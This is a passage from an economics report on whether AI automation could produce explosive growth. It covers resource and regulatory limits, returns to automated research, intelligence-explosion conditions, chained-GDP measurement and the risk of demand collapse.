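Energy is a bigger problem. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. If the economy switched entirely to electricity, at the costs projected for 2030, the growth rate would fall to 50 percent with nuclear power or 45 percent with solar panels and batteries. The solar case includes only four hours of storage, which is not enough to power a solar grid overnight, so the true cost would be higher.

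The table of doubling times includes only a mild version of this problem, in which mining and fuel extraction need twice as much capital and growth falls to 70 percent. Full electrification and construction lags together would lengthen the doubling time from 14 months to roughly 20. If people also consumed half of net output, doubling would take more than three years, and growth would fall below the explosive threshold.

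Davidson and Hadshar are more optimistic about resources, because shortages have never stopped economic growth. People have found substitutes, used materials more efficiently and improved their mines. But they usually had decades to do so. An economy that doubles every year would need to make the same adjustments in months, although it would also have far more engineering labour.

No industry produces land, so the input-output calculation leaves it out. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They also estimate that the solar energy reaching the Earth is about a thousand times human energy use. Even if industry could use only a tenth of that energy, land and solar energy would both leave room for a 60- to 100-fold expansion.

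Yearly doubling would use that up in six or seven years if industry still needed as much land and energy per unit of output as it does now. These limits could therefore make an industrial explosion short, but they don't rule one out.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) makes a related criticism of AK models in general. Growth eventually fades if output rises even slightly less than in proportion to the stock of machines, as it does in GATE when land has any weight. But if each 1 percent increase in capital raised output by 0.95 percent, a tenfold expansion would reduce output per machine by 11 percent, which would hardly slow the first few doublings.

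### Regulation and slow adoption

Binder expects governments to slow automation but doubts they could stop it. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in another. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two countries would fail unless they could keep the technology out of every other country.

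Erdil and Besiroglu similarly point out that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, but both were smuggled abroad anyway. They expect controls on AI to slow its spread without stopping it, as controls on nuclear weapons have done.

The British case shows how hard it is to keep a technology from rivals who want it, but governments routinely restrict industry on their own territory. Mines, power stations and factories are large, immobile and easy to inspect. A small country that welcomed robots would have to import machine tools and chips at first, so the countries that make them could hold it back. Competition between governments is a good reason to doubt that a worldwide ban would last, but a weaker reason to expect growth near the ceiling.

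Rules about building permits, mining and power lines would directly affect Binder's calculation, while rules that require human doctors, lawyers or babysitters would hardly affect it. Denain and Rivière report that a new factory takes as little as 6 to 9 months to build in China but usually two years or more in the West.

Binder thinks slow adoption would at worst cause a delay, one that is short compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. Companies may find it easier to take on AI workers than to adopt earlier technologies, because a capable worker can adapt to an existing business. An automated industrial sector might not need to wait for old companies to change, since new ones could grow alongside them.

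A long enough delay could still prevent explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a 10,000-fold increase in output spread evenly over 80 years, which is growth of only 12 percent a year. They think the transition to full automation would take 30 to 40 years at the very most. Over 40 years, the same increase would average 26 percent a year, but growth would be faster towards the end, when machines took over the last tasks holding back production. They consider difficulties with general-purpose robots one of the more convincing reasons to expect a slow transition.

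### Would anyone reinvest so much?

An economy that reinvests everything uses its machines to make more machines and leaves nothing for people to consume. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that this must eventually reach a limit, because people are the final customers for everything the economy produces. If the owners of capital spent all their income on building more capital, production would outstrip consumption, profits would collapse, and the new factories would sit unused like China's empty housing developments.

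The objection is strong against full reinvestment that lasts indefinitely, but weaker against high reinvestment for a decade, because investors often build now to sell later. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that some East Asian countries have saved about 40 percent of their output. That is close to the 44 percent needed for explosive growth in Binder's calculation, although the East Asian figure includes savings that replaced worn-out capital.

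Competition could push reinvestment higher. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes two hypothetical countries that start at the same size and can each grow by at most 80 percent a year. One reinvests all its output and the other reinvests half, and within two years the first produces about twice as much as the second. A government that feared its neighbour would have a strong reason to keep up, since a larger industrial base can produce more weapons. This reasoning applies less well to companies, which also need customers who can pay.

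Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that doubled every 20 months would grow tenfold in less than six years. If demand for more goods weakened after that, growth near the ceiling would depend on arms races or new uses for enormous amounts of machinery.

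## Automated research: when new ideas make growth accelerate

Binder's automated economy doubles its output about once a year using 2017 production methods, and GATE keeps all technology outside AI at its 2025 level. Growth in such models can be fast, but it settles at a steady rate because each machine keeps producing the same amount. If machines also do research, each one can produce more every year, and the growth rate can rise.

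In the earlier example of AK growth, reinvesting 60 percent of output gave growth of 19 percent a year. If better methods double what each machine produces, reinvesting the same share raises growth to 43 percent. Whether growth keeps accelerating depends on how quickly research produces such improvements and whether they become too hard to find.

### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation of this form:

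g = θ A^(−φ) R^λ

A is the level of technology, g is its growth rate, R is research effort, and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent φ plays the same role as β in Restrepo's model. When φ is higher, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. When λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

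Human research effort grows only as fast as people train and hire researchers, but automated research effort can grow with technology, since doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. If R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−φ). Growth then accelerates if λ is larger than φ and slows if it is smaller.

The returns to research, r = λ/φ, are the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The table shows two cases in which λ is 1 and technology starts by growing 10 percent a year.

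| φ | r | Effect of each doubling of technology on the growth rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | Multiplies it by 1.15 | Growth reaches 30 percent after about 33 years |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | Multiplies it by 0.84 | Growth falls to 5 percent after 40 years |

In the first case, technology becomes infinite after 50 years, so the equation must stop describing reality before then. But the acceleration can be very slow. If technology started out growing by 2 percent a year instead of 10, growth would take more than 230 years to reach 30 percent. An r above 1 therefore means that growth accelerates, but it doesn't necessarily mean that growth will soon become explosive.

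### When machines do all the research

Aghion and colleagues treat research as a set of essential tasks, combined using the same task function that describes production. While people still do some of those tasks, the supply of human researchers limits progress. Automation helps by concentrating researchers on fewer tasks. With ρ at −0.65 and λ at 1, automating 1 percent of the remaining research tasks each year has the same long-run effect as increasing the number of researchers by 2.5 percent a year. If φ is 1.25, this raises technology's annual growth rate by two percentage points for as long as automation continues, but the rate does not keep rising.

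Full automation removes the human limit. If the number of research machines rises in step with technology and λ is 1, growth accelerates whenever φ is below 1, and technology becomes infinite in finite time. Aghion and colleagues also show that if σ is exactly 1, no task is scarce enough to stop progress, so growth can explode without full automation as long as machines do a large enough share of production and research.

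An r above 1 is necessary only if research effort grows no faster than technology. An economy that also builds more machines can devote more of them to research, so a lower r may be enough. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = A K^κ, where K is the stock of machines and κ shows how strongly output responds to it. Combined with the research equation, this gives a simple condition for accelerating growth:

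r + κ > 1

Suppose the economy doubles both its machines and its research effort. The extra machines give κ doublings of output, and better technology eventually gives another r doublings. If κ + r is greater than one, output has grown by more than the inputs, and reinvesting it makes the next doubling faster.

In an AK economy κ is 1, so any positive r meets the condition. Scarce land makes it harder to meet. If land has a weight of 0.3, the highest that GATE allows, κ is 0.7 and r must exceed 0.3. The best-known estimate of r for the whole economy is almost exactly 0.3.

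### Estimates of the returns to research

The whole-economy estimate comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared US productivity with research effort. Their figures imply an r of about 0.3, so research effort must grow by about 3 percent for each 1 percent of technological progress. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, collects the software estimates below, among others, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The hardware figure comes from Davidson's takeoff model.

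| Technology | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Running AI at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computing hardware | About 5 | No comparable interval |
| Whole US economy | About 0.3 | No comparable interval |

Most of the estimated ranges for r in software include 1, so the data don't show whether AI research would accelerate on its own. The whole-economy figure depends on what counts as research. If the relevant research effort had grown only half as fast as the measured effort, r would be about 0.6, which is still below 1 but would allow growth to accelerate despite a much larger drag from scarce land.

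The hardware figure is less decisive than it looks because it covers a period when chip companies increased their spending on laboratories and equipment as well as on researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that r is lower when only labour increases.

They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI compresses years of its own progress into months or less. To show how fast this could happen, they average estimates for three branches of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and φ = 1.01. Training efficiency now doubles about every four and a half months. After full automation, each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

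The result depends heavily on r, which is about 1.4 in this example. With an r of 1.07 and a λ of 1, the same tenfold acceleration would take more than seven years and about 51 doublings of efficiency. Both values of r are well within the published ranges, so those ranges are consistent with either an explosion or a gradual acceleration.

### Feedback between fields

AI software can also improve because chips get better or because a richer economy pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress in one field helps others. Growth explodes if these links and the extra research that higher output pays for together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

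Two fields can accelerate together even when neither could alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1 percent improvement in either software or hardware raises annual progress in that field by 0.7 percent and in the other by 0.4 percent. If only software improves, its annual progress rises by a smaller percentage than its level, so its growth rate falls. If both improve by 1 percent, annual progress in each rises by 1.1 percent, so both growth rates rise. If each field raised the other's progress by only 0.2 percent, annual progress in each would rise by 0.9 percent and both growth rates would fall.

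With many fields, these effects form a matrix. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, is above 1.

Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple version of the model mentioned earlier, in which fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks, to trends in AI. In this simulation, machines do all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. Jones and Tonetti's simulations contain a similar loop between output and research, but it is weak in their historical calibration.

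The six years depend on effects that nobody has measured well. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write out the condition for AI progress and find that the economic loops alone add five unknown quantities, including how much output rises when AI improves.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds of 50 percent that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. Chip production has the highest odds but is the slowest loop, because additional chips require factories that take years to build, while better software can be used almost immediately. A software explosion would therefore come sooner, if it happened at all, but acceleration that spreads through the whole economy is more likely to involve the physical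 expansion that Binder studies.

### Efficiency and capability

In the standard research equation, enough weak researchers can substitute for a strong one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If the equation were right, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

To avoid this implication, Tadepalli separates two kinds of AI progress. Efficiency is the amount of research AI does with a given amount of computing on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. With fixed numbers of human researchers and chips, sustained acceleration requires both

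λη / φ > 1 and λμ / ((1 − σ)φ) > 1

A 1 percent advance in technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do by μ percent. Here σ describes substitution between research tasks.

Progress in either efficiency or capability cannot make up for slow progress in the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually limit research, like the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's economy. When AI becomes capable of more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips are spread across more work, so each task gets less computing.

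Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for the efficiency condition and 3.45 for the capability condition. The capability estimate is based on AI time horizons. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the AI completes 50 percent of the time. Tadepalli assumes that research task lengths follow a long-tailed distribution, like task complexity in Korinek and Suh's unbounded case. On these estimates, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still do.

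That estimate is uncertain because it uses 96 tasks, mostly in software, to represent all AI research. Long projects that depend on judgement about what to study may not follow the same pattern. Even so, capability would become the main obstacle only if it improved far more slowly than estimated.

Efficiency is much closer to its threshold, and estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor of ten. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across 200,000 simulations, both conditions held in 49 percent of them. This is not a 49 percent probability, because the inputs are uncertain guesses drawn from historical data. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

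These conditions apply while people still do some research, however little. The model cannot describe full automation. In the model, AI that chooses research directions better than any person only increases efficiency. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could be the more serious omission.

### Why automated research might slow down

The value of r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so an r above 1 means automated research can overcome that difficulty. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this is probably true of AI, because software has improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. But computing power was also growing quickly, and if larger computers made some of the improvements possible, researchers with a fixed supply of chips would achieve less.

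Tadepalli cites evidence that this effect could be large. Researchers who reconstructed improvements in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023 accounted for a gain of almost 7,000-fold. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefits depend on scale. However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have focused on methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more computing power. If chips became scarce, developers might look for other methods.

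#### Experiments

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, and OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work besides final training runs. If automation multiplied the number of researchers by a hundred but total computing stayed the same, each would have a hundredth as much for tests. If researchers and experiments were equally important and combined like tasks with a σ of 0.61, even unlimited researchers would raise research output only 2.9-fold.

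It is unclear whether experiments are this hard to replace. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing range from zero to well above 1. Small experiments sometimes predict what will work in larger models, and automated researchers might become better at predicting this. But if useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, better software does not remove the shortage of computing. It lets researchers run a given experiment with less computing, but it also raises the scale at which they need to test their ideas.

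Time is a separate limit. The largest training runs can last three months or more, and additional researchers cannot speed up a run in which each calculation must finish before the next can start. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them in sequence.

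Trammell therefore adds the tools for dividing and coordinating research to the standard model. If these tools improve as fast as research effort grows, the usual condition still holds. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may be delayed, or automation may raise the growth rate only once. It is hard to tell from past data which will happen, because human research teams grew slowly enough that coordination was rarely the main constraint.

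Automated researchers can share everything they know without years of training, and they won't leave to found a rival company. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

In other sciences, experiments depend on much more than computing. Software developers can test a change to a program in minutes, while biologists may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to respond. Automated research could therefore transform AI software long before it had a similar effect on medicine or materials.

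#### Physical limits

Every technology has a limit, so r must eventually fall below 1. The important question is how much growth can accelerate before then. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's potential. Better code could at most double the program's speed, no matter how capable the AI that writes it is.

GATE caps improvements in software efficiency at 10,000-fold, or a little over 13 doublings. With the values that Chan and colleagues use, progress would become about 36 times as fast before reaching that ceiling. With an r of 1.07 and a λ of 1, it would become less than twice as fast. With those values, a tenfold acceleration would take 51 doublings, or an improvement of about two quadrillion times.

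The 10,000-fold ceiling is only an assumption, but the comparison shows why an r barely above 1 might produce no visible explosion. Hardware also has physical limits, though progress can continue if a new design replaces one that has reached its limit. The end of rapid growth in AI software would matter less to the wider economy if the resulting systems could already do research in every other field.

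### Automated research in 2026

AI already does a substantial part of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 percent of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed at debugging problems that experienced researchers could solve, though the researchers sometimes needed days.

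These figures measure how much work AI does, but not whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Cunningham and colleagues try to answer that with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Raising the score by one point takes about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so r is about 1. A one-point improvement must therefore raise research effort by at least 15 percent to sustain acceleration.

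Leading Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, or roughly 9 percent more productive per point. For growth to keep accelerating over the whole period, the staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, since technical workers in another survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

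So the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself on average over that period. It may be strengthening, because an additional point is worth more once AI can run whole projects than when it could only complete lines of code. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. But companies do not publish enough about their spending on researchers, experiments and AI labour for outsiders to calculate how strong the loop is now.

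Mathematics provides clearer evidence that AI can produce important new ideas. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A computer can check a proof step by step, so AI can try many approaches and discard those that fail. Few problems in running a hospital or a factory can be checked as quickly and reliably.

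Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of uneven progress is likely. AI progress could accelerate in narrow areas such as mathematics and software optimisation without accelerating in the messier work that makes up most of the economy. The gains might later spread, for example if AI discovered how to learn new jobs from very little data.

Their effect on productivity would also depend on whether research effort kept growing. With an r of 0.3, a single tenfold increase in research effort across the economy would eventually make technology only about twice as advanced as it would otherwise be. Lasting acceleration requires research effort to keep multiplying. So far, AI research is the only field where machines have come close to making that happen.

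Companies had noticed little effect from AI by early 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Their answers mostly concern how existing businesses use AI, so they provide almost no evidence about how much automated science could eventually add to growth.

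## Demand, prices and what GDP would measure after automation

If machines doubled physical output every year, as in Binder's calculation, while schools and hospitals still depended on people, official statistics might show only a short boom. Real GDP weights products by their prices, and automation would change those prices enormously. Some economists also doubt that people would buy so much output.

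### One economy at different prices

In a simple example, people spend half their income on manufactured goods and half on services that only people provide. The output of goods then doubles ten times, a 1,024-fold increase, while the quantity of services stays the same.

At the starting prices, total output rises about 512-fold, because goods, which were half of it, have grown 1,024-fold. But those prices no longer apply. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between goods and services is 0.5, the relative price of goods falls to about a millionth of what it was, and their share of spending drops from 50 percent to 0.1 percent. The value weights of automated tasks shift in the same way.

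Consumers would not feel 512 times as well off. One way to express their own valuation is to ask how much more of *both* goods and services they would have liked equally well. With σ at 0.5, the answer is

1 / (0.5/1,024 + 0.5) = 1.998

or just under twice as much. Even unlimited goods would raise the figure only to 2, because services are now a weak link in consumption.

### How statistical offices add up output

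Until 1996, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. *Estimating Methods* (BEA, 2023) describes the current method, which compares only neighbouring years. For each pair of years, BEA calculates growth once at the earlier year's prices and once at the later year's. It takes the geometric mean of the two results, called a Fisher index, and then chains the yearly figures by multiplying them together.

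In BEA's example, people go from buying 10 apples and 30 oranges to buying 20 of each, while both fruits become more expensive. Real spending on fruit rises by 20 percent at the old prices, 6 percent at the new ones and 12.7 percent by the Fisher index.

The table applies several methods to the economy of goods and services, assuming that goods output doubles once a year for ten years.

| Method | Measured rise in output |
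|---|---|
| First year's prices | 512-fold |
| Fisher index comparing only the first and last years | 23-fold |
| Yearly links, each at the earlier year's prices | 3.0-fold |
| Yearly links with the Fisher index, as in the United States | 2.1-fold |
| Consumers' own valuation | 2.0-fold |
| Last year's prices | 0.1 percent |

Chained US-style GDP would grow by 34 percent in the first year, 22 percent in the second and 13 percent in the third. Growth would be below 2 percent by the sixth year and 0.1 percent by the tenth, although factory output would still be doubling as quickly as at the start.

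International accounting guidance, which the IMF reproduces, also allows countries to link years at the earlier year's prices. Of two countries with identical economies, one could therefore report a tripling and the other a doubling. Linking more often reduces the error. Canada has chained its Fisher index quarterly since 2001 (Chevalier 2003, *Chain Fisher Volume Index*), and quarterly links would bring the Fisher figure here to almost exactly 2.0.

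The components of chained-dollar GDP also do not add up to the total. If this economy starts with a GDP of $100, its real goods output after ten years is $51,200 in chained dollars, while its real GDP is $212. BEA therefore advises calculating shares from current prices, which give the correct goods share of 0.1 percent.

Whether the boom fades depends heavily on σ. *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (Jones 2002) describes an economy of computers and oranges whose consumers always spend half their income on each, which corresponds to a σ of 1. If computer output doubled every year for ten years, chained GDP would rise 32-fold, or 41 percent a year, with no slowdown.

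It also depends on leaving out investment. GDP includes the machines that firms buy, and consumers' limited appetite for goods does not directly restrict those purchases. If investors kept spending a fifth of national income on machines whose production doubled every year, chained GDP would grow by about 15 percent a year even if nothing else grew. An industrial explosion would show up in GDP for as long as its owners kept spending a large part of their income on expanding it.

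### Could demand collapse?

This report has so far assumed that factories sell everything they make. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas examines what would have to be true for automation to leave them without customers.

The essay begins with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and no more. Machines take over fishing, and the workers move to harvesting coconuts. Then machines take over the harvesting too, and the workers have no income. The island could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200.

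In the formal model, people buy some baseline amount whatever their income, and spend a fraction of each further dollar they receive. With no investment, output is

output = baseline consumption / (1 − average fraction spent)

In Imas's example, workers spend 90 percent of each additional dollar of income and owners spend 20 percent. At first, labour receives 60 percent of income, so the average fraction spent is 0.62, and baseline spending of 38 gives an output of 100. AI then reduces labour's share to 5 percent and lowers prices by 30 percent. The average fraction spent falls to 0.235, while lower prices raise baseline spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

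How much labour income must disappear before output shrinks depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices. Imas's equation and starting numbers give these thresholds:

| Rise in baseline consumption | Output shrinks if labour's share falls below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 57% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 6% |
| 111% or more | It never shrinks |

The first row, which the example uses, makes the economy implausibly fragile. A 6-point fall in labour's share, about what the United States has seen since the early 2000s, would reduce output by 5 percent, yet US output has grown considerably since then. The static model exaggerates the danger because it does not count whatever owners save as demand.

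#### What owners do with their savings

Normally, someone borrows those savings to buy machines or buildings. If there are too few borrowers, interest rates fall until investment looks attractive. Imas therefore adds investment and a floor on interest rates to the model. Before AI, investment makes up 15 percent of output. Afterwards, it would have to exceed 50 percent to keep output at 100. If it stays at 15 percent, output falls to about 37.

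Imas considers investment above 50 percent of output unrealistic without many more profitable projects. Yet Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy reinvests 56 percent of its output and grows by 18 percent a year. In both models, owners save most of their income. The economy booms if those savings buy machines that earn a good return, and slumps if nobody can find a use for more machines.

Just after full automation, good uses for capital should be easy to find, since machines could build more machines without waiting for workers. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel finds it hard to imagine investors with access to AGI declining to build more data centres and chip factories. Trammell adds that some rich people want ever more capital, for example to explore the universe. They would save the most and eventually own most of the wealth,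 so owners who want little more would matter less and less.

These are good reasons to doubt an early collapse. A collapse is harder to rule out after decades of expansion, just as the earlier objection to endless reinvestment is harder to dismiss by then.

#### Sharing the income

Redistribution would address the problem more directly. In Imas's example, households that spend 90 percent of their income would need 57 percent of all income to keep output at 100. Wages provide only 5 percent, so these households would need to receive about 55 percent of capital income.

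Imas prefers to give everyone a share of the capital through a fund like Alaska's, which pays dividends to residents. People could not sell their stakes, so nobody could lose both their wages and their capital. In the interview with Patel, Imas worries that a universal basic income would leave people dependent on whoever was in power. Shares would offer stronger legal protection, but someone would have to choose the right companies, and the returns would take time.

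Imas concludes that AI probably will not shrink the economy. A contraction would require nearly all labour income to disappear rapidly, owners to have a firm limit on how much they want, savings to go uninvested, and governments to do nothing. Weaker versions of these conditions could still slow growth.

#### Too little saving

Output can also fall for the opposite reason. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save part of their wages for retirement and those savings pay for the economy's capital. When software lasts longer, programmers' pay rises at first, but old code later competes with new programmers. Wages then fall, and so do savings, which leaves less capital and lowers output.

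In one simulation, where people save a fifth of their wages, national income rises by 7.8 percent and later falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level. The capital stock shrinks by 65 percent. If people save 85 percent of their wages instead, they are permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, which would give governments and pension funds plenty of time to respond.

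The remedies for a shortage of demand and a shortage of capital conflict, because the first gives income to people who spend it and the second gives it to people who save. Wider ownership of capital could help with both shortages, since it gives people dividends to spend and assets they keep.

### Productivity taken as free time

People may also use higher productivity to work less. Working hours have fallen as countries have become richer, and very fast growth could speed up the decline. If wages rose by 10 percent a year, someone who started work at 21 could earn the same income at 35 in about a quarter of the hours. Many people would probably shorten their week, retire early or take years off. If output per hour doubled and everyone worked half as long, GDP would stay the same even though people would be much better off.

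Shorter working hours could absorb only a limited amount of growth. Cutting the working week from 40 hours to 15 would offset a 2.7-fold rise in output per hour, which growth of 30 percent a year would produce in less than four years.

Leisure would slow growth most while a few essential tasks still needed people, since shorter hours in those tasks would hold back everything that relied on them. After full automation, production could continue even if everyone stopped working. Growth might then slow because people decided they had enough machines and stopped building more, but not because they worked less.

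### New things to buy

Imas's islanders stop wanting more partly because there are only two things to buy. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists could study how much people gain from extra horses and conclude that welfare was close to its upper limit. Even if they measured those gains correctly, their conclusion might be badly wrong, because later generations would also benefit from new products such as antibiotics and recorded music.

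A model with a fixed list of goods can be wrong about an automated economy in the same way. It may understate how much people will want to buy and how much better off they can become. But new goods do not necessarily raise measured growth.

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, describes an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5 percent a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1 percent a year. People eat as well as they would have without the music, and they have the music too. But as food becomes abundant, they spend a growing share of their income on quartets, so GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent.

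If the quartets later disappeared, GDP would fall further. The economy would then have the same food as one that never had quartets, but a lower real GDP. Chained GDP therefore depends on an economy's history as well as on what it currently produces. Trammell shows that this problem goes away only if everyone has the same tastes and the rich divide their spending among goods in the same proportions as the poor.

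GDP growth can stay steady even if every good eventually becomes unlimited. In another of Trammell's examples, each good in turn becomes free and unlimited, as digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* already are. By then people spend their money on newer goods that are still scarce. GDP growth never accelerates, because it gives weight only to goods that people still pay for. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, similarly explains stable GDP growth by the introduction of a constant number of new goods in each period, without requiring the variety or quality of goods to grow exponentially.

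A separate, more familiar problem is that GDP can miss the benefit when a new good first appears. If people would have paid $50 for free software, GDP leaves out that $50 benefit. Economists working on a measure called GDP-B ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up such products. Estimates based on purchases depend on assumptions about demand at prices nobody has paid. Diewert and Feenstra (2019), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, found that the gain from new frozen juices was about five times as large under one common assumption as under another.

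Trammell thinks growth after automation could still be very fast despite all this. Robots that build robots could multiply extremely quickly. For comparison, an octopus can produce about 250,000 offspring in a year. New goods might also come from industries that grow faster than average. If machines can do everything, the middle half of his range for peak GDP growth runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate.

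Trammell also sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or historical artefacts, permanently restrains GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. Together, the two imply a median peak of about ten times today's growth rate. World growth is about 3 percent, so that peak would be roughly at the threshold for explosive growth. The width of the range is more informative than the median, because Trammell expects full automation and still cannot say whether GDP growth would be moderate or astronomical.

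### Services that people want from people

Automation could also shift spending towards things that customers value because a person made or provided them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and crafts in it.

Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who found that rising incomes explain over 75 percent of the past movement of spending between farming, manufacturing and services, and that changes in relative prices explain the rest. In 2022, the richest fifth of US households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap was wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

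Imas and colleagues also ran experiments in which people bid for art prints. Learning that a print was the only copy raised its value by 44 percent if a person had made it, but by only 21 percent if AI had. Imas thinks this desire for exclusive things is hard to satisfy, because it depends on having what other people lack.

Art is a favourable case for this theory, since buyers care a lot about who made it. Parents value a nursery teacher for reasons other than the exclusion of other children. Imas points out that the broader sector already employs nearly 50 million Americans, but that figure doesn't show how many customers prefer a person, because patients who see a nurse today, for example, have no capable robot to choose instead. Imas accepts that economists need much better data on how much extra people would pay to keep a human in each kind of work.

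Trammell replies to Imas that comparing rich and poor households is misleading. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people today are hundreds of times richer than people were then. Yet people today spend almost nothing on performers, because inventors kept giving them other things to buy. AI could have the same effect by creating new products faster than people develop a taste for human company. This is a strong objection to predicting future spending from what billionaires buy today, though it leaves open whether people would accept machines as teachers or carers.

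If Imas is right, demand for human services would make a collapse less likely, because owners would keep spending and much of that money would become wages. It would also hold down measured growth, because the number of people who can provide these services is limited. A growing share of spending would therefore go to services whose quantity hardly rises, as in the economy of goods and services described earlier.

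### What to measure alongside GDP

To follow an industrial expansion, statisticians could track energy use and count robots, chips, steel and power stations separately. Trammell recommends energy use for judging how quickly people are using up available resources. It would miss improvements in efficiency, but changes in consumer prices would not distort it. Valuing all output at fixed prices would be less reliable, because a product that has become very cheap could dominate the total. In Trammell's example, if someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output valued at the old price of juice would be astronomical, though little would have changed for most people.

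Total consumption would be a poor guide to living standards if most income went to a few owners. Median household consumption would show whether ordinary people shared in the gains, and figures for wages, dividends and government payments would show where their money came from. Separate figures for investment would help distinguish a boom in machine building from a rise in what people can buy.

Welfare depends on more than consumption, so Jones and Klenow's measure combines consumption with life expectancy, leisure and inequality. An early version put Western European living standards at 90 percent of the American level, compared with 71 percent for income alone. A measure like this would count shorter working hours as a gain, but new kinds of goods would still be hard to value.

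Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to include new goods by studying what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If someone pays $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk, the implied value of a statistical life is $10 million. People should pay more for safety when their lives contain more worth living for. They also pay more when an extra dollar matters less to them, so the method uses interest rates to separate the two. For a single year of life, the relationship that Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, starts from implies

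growth in wellbeing = growth in the value of a life-year + discount rate − interest rate

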